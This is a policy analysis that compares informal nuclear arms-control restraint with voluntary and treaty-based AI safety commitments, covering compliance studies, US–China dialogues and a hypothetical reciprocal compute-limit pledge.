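| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Federal agencies | Revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nobody | No known endorsement or rejection |
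| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Anyone, for the promise to publish a safety policy | No known endorsement or rejection |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | A conference of the parties, once in force | Left the signature in place |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, November 2024 | Nobody | Agreed with China on a related principle in November 2026 |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nobody | Refused to sign |

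### The order Trump revoked and the promises he left alone

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House about their most powerful models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to let testers attack their models in search of dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with one another and the government. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Other commitments were to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could do. The last two covered research on risks to society and the use of AI on problems such as disease.

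The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticize the government for creating no mechanism to monitor compliance.

Biden added legal requirements by executive order on October 30, 2023. Developers of the largest models had to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump ended this requirement when he revoked the order on his first day back in office. The companies' own commitments remained because a president cannot withdraw a promise made by a company. These commitments outlasted the only measure with legal force, but nobody in government was checking whether the companies kept them.

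Some government testing of AI models continued under the Trump administration. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, access to their models. The administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", but the office went on testing the two companies' models.

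### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public record. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and searched the companies' publications for evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs, largely because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

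The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple met four. The results for individual practices varied more than the averages suggest:

| Practice promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 |
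| Reporting inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Sharing nonpublic information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teaming for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Running a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

Companies had their own reasons to follow the practices at the top of the table. They describe what their models can do to help sell them, and Wang and colleagues attribute that result to market forces. All 16 companies met the indicator on joining a forum because they belonged to a government-created consortium. The practices at the bottom bring in fewer customers, and some expose a company to scrutiny.

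The results on security are harder to interpret. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, it cannot be higher than 21.) Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights from theft, and good reason not to publish how they do it. A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any.

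The highest average, 92 percent for labeling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that made no models for generating them generally passed automatically. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment. Six of the eight helped run an industry body that sets standards for these labels, so they may have wanted the labels anyway.

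The researchers stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, three weeks before Trump took office. The low scores therefore describe how companies behaved under the administration that had obtained the promises, and the change of government cannot explain them. The study cannot show how companies behaved after that administration left.

The scores also cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent, although both groups had at least 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

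### The safety policies promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the more specific promise to each publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four others joined later. Each policy would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below that level. If the company could not do that, it would not develop or deploy the model.

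By March 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a policy, according to a count by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later graded the twelve policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent.

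These criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score does not necessarily mean a company broke its word. But the researchers also found that companies generally failed to say at what level of capability they would pause development. That gap is more serious because the promise to stop was the most demanding part of the commitments.

Some companies published their safety documents late. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and published it in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was honoring them.

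Others weakened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. It argued that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

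Both companies were responding mainly to competitors rather than to the change of president. But Anthropic also complained that the government had turned to competitiveness and economic growth and made little progress on safety. The new administration may therefore have weakened the promises indirectly, by making it less likely that competitors would ever face rules holding them to the same standard.

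Meanwhile, some of what the companies had promised became law. In September 2025 California adopted a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and the European Union asks for similar documents under its AI rules. A company that still publishes a safety policy in 2026 may only be obeying the law, so the policy is weak evidence that the company is keeping its Seoul promise. Still, the promise probably helped bring about the laws, since legislators could require something a dozen companies were already doing.

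### From Bletchley to the refusal in Paris

Governments promised less than the companies did. In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to identify AI risks of shared concern, study them together and keep meeting. Their Bletchley Declaration contained no numbers or deadlines, so it would be hard to show that any government had broken it.

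Work begun around the Bletchley summit continued under later governments, most clearly in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. An international group of scientists also kept producing the AI risk report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, though the United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

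The Paris summit took place in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) took his remarks as a sign that the administration might prefer to move away from multilateral governance. Britain objected instead that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

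The refusal did not cancel any earlier commitment, and it was a poor guide to what the two governments did next. Britain kept testing models, as it had said at Bletchley it would. The United States signed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, although that text was also voluntary and contained few specifics.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). Sandia considered this the most significant result of the AI talks that the two countries had opened in Geneva that May.

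The statement required little of either country. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* notes that the Biden administration had issued a memorandum the month before prohibiting the use of AI to bypass existing launch procedures. China had until then resisted making a public declaration, so its main concession was to make one. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

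The two leaders also did not set up a way to check compliance, and satellite images cannot show what software a command center uses. Brookings notes in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that their declaration was not a formal agreement.

A year later the Trump administration voted against a similar principle at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on December 1, 2025, on the risks of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote as consistent with the administration's wider outlook on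 AI.

But the vote does not show that the United States had abandoned human control. Britain and France were among the nine opponents the United Nations listed in the earlier committee vote, and both had joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained, although Xi had made the Lima statement with Biden. The nuclear powers may have objected less to the principle than to other states telling them how to run their arsenals.

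In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) was still proposing that Trump and Xi reaffirm the Lima commitment. That September in Washington, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

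The dialogue has a new name but closely resembles the one Biden's officials began in Geneva. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

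The understanding on military AI followed in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Taken literally, this covers far more than the Lima statement, because a nuclear strike is only one kind of major military operation. But it is weaker in one respect, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne carried, and he was giving a television interview rather than reading an agreed text. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

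The idea of human control therefore outlasted Biden's presidency, although Trump presented it as his own agreement with Xi rather than a renewal of Biden's. It may have been easier to revive than other commitments because neither country wants a machine to start a war. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have more potential than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Its researchers have started a project to find measures that Beijing and "different political leaders in Washington" might accept.

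### A signed treaty on AI

The closest formal parallel to SALT II and the CTBT is the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature, along with Britain, Israel, the EU and six other European states (Eunews, 2024).

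Albania became the 21st signatory to the Council of Europe's AI convention on June 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By then only the EU had ratified it, on May 15. The Council of Europe says the 21 include every G7 member, which means it still counts the United States. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no separate signatures by France, Germany or Italy, so the organization is evidently counting them through the EU.

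The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth ratification. If the fifth came on January 10, 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on May 1. Unlike the CTBT, it can enter into force without ratification by the United States.

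Biden left office four and a half months after the signing without ratifying the convention, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting to. But the Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the signature, as the Bush administration did with the Rome Statute in 2002, so any duty under Article 18 may still apply. It is hard to say what that duty would forbid, because the convention sets out general principles and leaves each country much freedom in applying them to private companies. For the same reason, the administration has little to gain by renouncing the signature.

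### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed a new declaration in Paris, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signers cited the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork, so the earlier promises still had some use as a starting point.

The published lists of signers differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), Canada's list left out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but included a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian government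 said the declaration remained open to new signers, which may explain the difference.

Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have ways to shut down models under their control, including models still in training or used internally. Outsiders can read a disclosure, but they would need access to a company's systems to know whether a shutdown mechanism works.

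The promise that could provide such access commits developers to supporting evaluation by independent experts only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could therefore keep this promise without changing anything, and one that allows none could argue that testing was not appropriate. The signers also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards and to independent evaluation, but only where national authorities have established or recognized the standards.

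Some of the other promises will be easier to check. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and who contributes to it, although the declaration sets no deadline. The French group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). This is fair, since the text provides no penalties.

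Three weeks later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed another agreement, the Manchester Compact. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members to accept four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good and is kept away from bad actors.

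The third guardrail would go further than the Paris Call if the final text left out the qualifications. But the compact is still only a proposal, with no signers or agreed wording. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

The compact would also need support from governments that stayed out of the Paris Call. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to back it. Both belong to the G20, so Burnham will at least negotiate with them directly.

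Burnham's government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces AI-specific legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the negotiations take a long time, British developers could be subject only to voluntary promises in the meantime, and a later government could drop the plan.

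## Why restraint outlasted ratification failures, and whether AI meets the same conditions

The United States stayed within SALT II's ceilings for almost seven years after the Senate shelved the treaty, and it has conducted no nuclear explosive test in the 27 years since the Senate rejected the CTBT. No court or international body could have forced it to do either. Writers on informal cooperation have proposed several reasons why governments keep such promises, and each fits some cases better than others.

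### Restraint that either side can end

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, discussed a nuclear test moratorium then in force in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958 without detailed negotiations or a document to ratify. Schelling doubted that public opinion could fully explain their restraint. Each government also knew that the others would probably resume testing if it did. He argued that the same expectation is the main sanction behind a signed arms control agreement. It does not require trust, and Schelling thought that two enemies might have to admit their distrust before they could see what they both stood to gain.

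Restraint of this kind can also end quickly. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, describe three ways to seek restraint without a treaty. A government can take several conciliatory steps without waiting for a response. It can take one step and continue only if its rival does something similar. Or it can announce what it will do and what it expects in return, which they call conditional reciprocity. Reagan's 1982 pledge not to undercut SALT II and Lavrov's 2026 promise to respect New START's limits were both of this third kind.

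Clinton's 1993 moratorium was also formally conditional, but he kept it after China and France tested. Fear of the other side's response therefore explains the observance of SALT II better than it explains the halt in testing.

Reciprocity also depends on each government judging the other's conduct fairly accurately. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) simulated arms races in which each government had a biased view of the other. They noted that a larger bias would make it almost impossible to bargain through actions alone. American analysts had a real bias of this sort in the dispute over the 150-kiloton test limit, overestimating Soviet yields for years. The limit survived anyway, so something besides accurate perception must have protected it.

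### Flexible promises

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, lists the advantages of informal agreements. Governments can avoid a visible national pledge and the obstacles to ratification, reach agreement quickly, and change or renounce the agreement later. But informal agreements are less credible. A state that signs and ratifies a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, while an informal promise is easier to overlook and reinterpret.

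Flexibility helped in 1999, when Republican senators who opposed a permanent test ban could accept a moratorium that any president could end. It also helped Reagan's officials, who disagreed about SALT II. In March 1981 the State Department said the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint, but officials kept arguing for another year before Reagan adopted that position.

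The best-known official case for this approach is the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), a draft article by the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each take steps of their own, in consultation with the other but not necessarily under a signed agreement. He noted that both were already taking such steps with SALT II and the unratified testing treaties. These steps could also lead to treaties. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed three years later.

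Adelman admitted that his approach was bland and that nobody would ever organize a parade for it. He also complained that frequent changes of leadership hurt arms control. Five American presidents had dealt with Brezhnev, and new administrations felt obliged to start again. Informal restraint does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because a new president can drop it without asking anyone. Adelman's own support did not last long, and by March 1986 he was urging Reagan to act on Soviet violations.

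Flexibility therefore explains why governments accept limits they would not ratify. It does less to explain why they keep to those limits, since it also let Reagan abandon SALT II without a vote.

### Promises that cost little

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states may keep most of their agreements because they choose ones that are easy to keep. Other scholars had found that states usually comply, and had concluded that punishment matters little. The paper compares that reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

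They measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement offers a greater temptation to cheat, so it needs a greater punishment to hold it together. In simplified form, an agreement holds if

G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here G is what a state gains by cheating once, and L is what it loses in each later period while the other side retaliates. The retaliation lasts n periods, and d is the weight the state gives to each period relative to the one before. With d at 0.95, as in the paper, two periods of retaliation deter cheating if G is no more than about 1.85 times L. If retaliation never ends, the limit rises to 19 times L. In the paper's example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about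 37 percent.

By this measure they judged SALT II shallow. It let MIRVed land-based missiles increase by 40 percent before 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. At the signing, the two countries declared a combined 1,158 launchers for such missiles, and the treaty allowed 1,640, which supports the first figure.

Reagan exceeded the SALT II limits in November 1986 even though staying within them would have been cheaper at the time, so low cost does not explain why the restraint ended when it did. Most of the costs he avoided would have come later, because the Pentagon planned to arm many more bombers.

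The test moratorium fits the theory only if one considers who bore the burden. Taxpayers spent heavily to replace tests with the stewardship program, but that money meant restraint took little from the weapons laboratories, which were best placed to oppose it.

### What happens if a president does nothing

The moratorium on nuclear testing continues unless a president acts to end it. That president would have to pay for preparations and explain why tests are necessary when the laboratories certify the warheads without them. The 1992 legal ban lapsed in 1998, but by then the government had built programs that made testing easier to give up.

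SALT II, by contrast, required a new decision with each Trident submarine, and Reagan's advisers reopened the argument each time. Congress's request supporting the policy, which Lipson traces to the 1984 Defense Authorization Act, ran only through the end of 1985. Five months later, Reagan announced that he would stop observing the limits.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was even more exposed to a change of president. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and international inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, and under American law the president had to keep renewing the waivers that suspended the sanctions. President Trump withdrew in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors found Iran still complying at first, but that it reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.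 The deal had precise numerical limits and much better verification than SALT II, but it still did not survive a successor who opposed it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was restraint cheap? | Could each side see the other's conduct? | Was the line clear? | Did anything domestic hold it in place? | What ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II limits, 1980–1986 | At first, but costs were rising | Launchers, yes | Yes for the ceilings, less so for "new" missiles | A request from Congress, until the end of 1985 | Reagan's decision to exceed them |
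| 150-kiloton limit, 1976–1990 | Yes | Roughly, with large errors | Yes | Little, but weapons programs could continue under it | Ratification made it binding |
| US test moratorium, since 1992 | Yes for the laboratories, once they had funding | Large tests, yes; very small ones, no | Yes, apart from disputes over tiny explosions | The stewardship program and, until 1998, a law | Still in force |
| START II, 1993–2002 | No for Russia | Yes, through START I inspections | Yes | Nothing that made Russia scrap its MIRVs | Russia's exit, after the US left the ABM Treaty |
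| New START limits after expiry, 2026 | Probably, for a year | Launchers, yes; warheads, poorly | Yes | Nothing legal | The US made no matching pledge |

The burden a restraint imposed explains how long it lasted better than its clarity or how easily compliance could be monitored. The two longest-lasting restraints demanded little of the people who might have opposed them, while START II, which was expensive for Russia, never took effect. All five restraints were fairly clear, so clarity cannot explain why only some lasted. Good monitoring was not essential either, since the 150-kiloton limit survived 14 years of poor measurements and accusations of cheating. Domestic arrangements help explain why the test moratorium outlasted the SALT II limits, although both began with fairly broad support.

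Five cases are too few to settle the question. They involve mostly the same two governments and often the same officials, and once a government has kept a restraint, it is easy to conclude that it required little sacrifice. SALT II and the test moratorium are also well known because they lasted. The 1958 moratorium and the Iran deal each lasted about three years, and including more such failures would make informal restraint look less durable. Without a full list of such promises, nobody can say how often they survive.

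### Backing for a treaty and backing for restraint

Reagan opposed SALT II but kept to its limits, which Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* called "the strange course of observing but not ratifying". This is less strange if we separate support for a treaty from support for the restraint it requires. Carter lacked the votes for SALT II in 1980, and Clinton lacked them for the CTBT in 1999, but many opponents of each treaty were still content at the time to leave the weapons it covered roughly as they were.

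The voting rules account for part of the difference. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, but they cannot make a president exceed a limit or explode a warhead. In 1986, 53 senators asked Reagan to stay within the SALT limits, which was a majority of the Senate but short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

People also object to treaties for reasons that do not apply to restraint. They may dislike a permanent commitment, distrust the president who negotiated it, or want something in return for their vote. Paul Nitze and Sam Nunn withheld support from SALT II in 1979, and in 1986 both argued against exceeding its limits.

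Restraint can lose its support while the legal position hardly changes. SALT II's limits were not legally binding in June 1985, when George Shultz defended them, or in November 1986, when he no longer did.

The same distinction applies to AI. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement but kept a government office that tests AI models. But its silence on the Bletchley Declaration shows little about whether anyone in office supports the work the declaration describes.

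### Whether governments can see a training run

Satellites could count missile silos, and seismometers could detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions. However, a data center training an AI model looks much the same from outside as one doing other work. The finished model is a file that a company can copy and move without leaving anything for a satellite to photograph.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, concludes that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". McBride and Thierer (2025) add in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that monitors would need deep access to models, data and private code, which they think companies and governments are very unlikely to grant. The United States showed similar reluctance when it rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared for companies' trade secrets,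 as Wasil and colleagues note.

One way to verify limits on AI would be to track the chips used to develop it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that advanced AI depends on thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, track new ones from the factory, and check how they are used.

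How hard the plan is to enforce depends heavily on the threshold. If a modern chip performs roughly 2 × 10^15 useful operations a second, a hundred chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 58 days, and a single chip would reach 10^22 in the same time. Inspectors would therefore have to find even small groups of chips. A threshold a thousand times higher would be much easier to police, because a hundred chips would need about 160 years to reach it, but it would permit much more capable models.

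SALT II involved a similar compromise. Adelman noted in his US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency article that the treaties limited launchers because they were easy to count, which encouraged both countries to put more warheads on each one. A limit on computation would likewise encourage developers to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, but would verify this through interviews and whistleblowers, which provide weaker evidence than a count of chips.

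Chip monitoring is therefore a good answer to the claim that nothing about AI can be counted, but it does less to address the complaint that the things we can count may not be the ones that matter. Arms control has had the same problem for decades.

### Work that someone has to keep doing

A country complies with a test ban by not conducting nuclear tests, but many AI commitments require continuing work: testing each new model, reporting incidents and publishing results. A government that opposes such a commitment can end this work without announcing anything, by cutting a budget or leaving posts empty. A company can do the same by giving its testers less time.

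The contrast with arms control is only partial. SALT II required the Navy to dismantle submarines, and the test moratorium has relied on a large program of continuing work. That program lasted because it gave powerful laboratories money and a purpose. The office that tests AI models for the US government survived a change of president and a change of name, perhaps because officials who cared little for "AI safety" still wanted to know what the models could do. An AI commitment that depends on continuing work is more likely to last if that work provides something the next government will want.

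Some AI commitments could also take the form of abstention, such as not training above a certain scale or not letting software order a nuclear launch. But developers release new models so often that a training limit would soon require a new decision about whether to comply with each model, as SALT II did with each new Trident submarine.

### Companies instead of two governments

Two governments controlled the arsenals that SALT II limited. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a study excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* predicts that they will push the technology forward whatever governments do. Companies built missiles too, but each missile maker in effect had one customer, its government, which decided how many to buy. An AI developer has millions of customers and several close competitors.

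Governments have some power over companies because they can license data centers and restrict chip sales. James Lewis of CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that states should negotiate AI agreements themselves and not admit company leaders as equals. He also thinks each additional participant makes agreement harder. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would be simpler, but other developers could eventually overtake the two countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did.

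The same study of nuclear history raises what may be a more serious difference: AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, additional nuclear weapons add little to its security. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs could therefore tell Reagan in 1985 that keeping or scrapping some old missiles would hardly matter in a war. Few companies or generals are likely to say this about the next AI model. If Downs and his co-authors are right that states keep promises that require little sacrifice, AI limits strict enough to matter are less likely to hold.

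### Limits that go out of date

SALT II's negotiators spent almost seven years on a treaty that was meant to last six and a half. AI capabilities can change substantially within months. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. If an agreement capped training runs at 10^24 operations, then two years later a developer could stay under the cap and produce a model that would have needed 25 times as much computation when the agreement was signed. The cap would then permit far more than the negotiators intended.

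Schelling warned in 1960 that new evidence could undermine the case for a measure by the time governments agreed on its details. Between two conferences on a test ban, for instance, scientists had found new ways to conceal explosions. Lewis similarly argues that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that will last.

Governments could adjust the number, as Scher and colleagues would allow. This is easier under an informal agreement than under a treaty that needs 67 votes for every amendment, but each adjustment gives an unhappy government a chance to refuse.

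Another response is to choose a line that does not depend on a number. In his book on autonomous weapons, excerpted in the BlueDot compilation, Paul Scharre finds that complete bans have usually worked better than complicated rules about use, and cites Schelling's example of poison gas. Enemies can understand "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises many questions. The closest AI equivalent is human control over nuclear weapons, which has already survived a change of president, but nobody outside a command center can easily check it. So far, no AI limit seems both easy to check and likely to last.

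### Binding limits or talks

Scher and colleagues conclude that only a binding, verified agreement would be enough. The United States and China would lead it, other countries would join, and members would enforce it with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting prohibited projects. They accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets, but they consider these drawbacks less serious than even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. They admit that the political will does not exist, but warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread.

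The R Street Institute recommends that the United States talk to China but sign no limits. As a warning, it cites Japan, which left the interwar naval treaties and built freely, while its former partners had organized their fleets around the limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge biological weapons program. It prefers voluntary norms and crisis channels, much like the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. McBride and Thierer also favor dialogue without binding constraints.

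These examples can also support strengthening agreements rather than staying out of them. Downs and colleagues see a need for stronger enforcement, noting that American ships also broke the naval limits. Two carriers weighed closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000. Wasil and colleagues take the failure of the biological weapons treaty as evidence that AI agreements need verification. Japan's exit was also public, so its partners could have responded sooner than they did.

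R Street's argument is strongest where cheating would be hard to detect, as it still is in much AI research. The argument is weaker for large data centers, and R Street overlooks promises like Reagan's, which bind a country only while the other side complies. MIRI takes the danger more seriously, but the CTBT's history suggests that its plan would be very hard to get through the Senate. Even a ratified agreement can lose its inspections, as New START did. In the near term, a conditional political commitment with a few measurable terms seems more achievable than the MIRI plan and more useful than talks alone.

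### One pledge, rewritten

The Paris Call's promise on independent evaluation is so qualified that it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it. Suppose the United States and China instead made the following political commitment, in which the numbers are only illustrative.

No developer in either country will use more than 10^27 operations to train a model, including any later training of the same model. Every data center with more than 10,000 AI chips will report its largest runs each quarter to a joint technical body, which may inspect the center's records. Each government will observe the limit as long as the other does. If the body finds a breach in one country, the other country's government may raise its own limit by the same amount. Either government can leave on 60 days' notice. They will review the limit every March and keep it if they cannot agree on a new one.

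The reporting line and the limit are reasonably consistent. At the speed assumed earlier, a data center just below the reporting line would need about 19 months to exceed the limit. Four such sites working together could exceed it in about five months, so the body would also need to track chip sales.

Reciprocity protects a limit only if each government values the other's restraint. Suppose a new American president takes office and calls the pledge fatally flawed. He could withdraw in 60 days. Withdrawal would also free Chinese developers from the limit, which might make him hesitate. But if he believed that American companies would win an open race, he might welcome it.

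He might prefer to let the pledge weaken gradually by withholding money from the technical body. The International Monitoring System survived similar threats partly because it gave the United States useful information. The AI body would be safer if it gave American officials information about Chinese data centers that they could not get elsewhere, and if data center operators funded it through fees. A domestic law requiring the quarterly reports would also help, since he could not repeal it by himself.

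A president could also accuse China of cheating, as Reagan accused the Soviet Union over the SS-25. The rule on later training closes one loophole, but governments would surely find others to argue about. Adelman observed that the public response was muted when Reagan reported seven Soviet violations and probable violations in 1984. Naming a limited response in advance would give a president a way to answer a breach without abandoning the whole agreement.

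The review clause matters most if he is merely indifferent, because the pledge stays in force if he does nothing, whereas one that expired every March would have lapsed.

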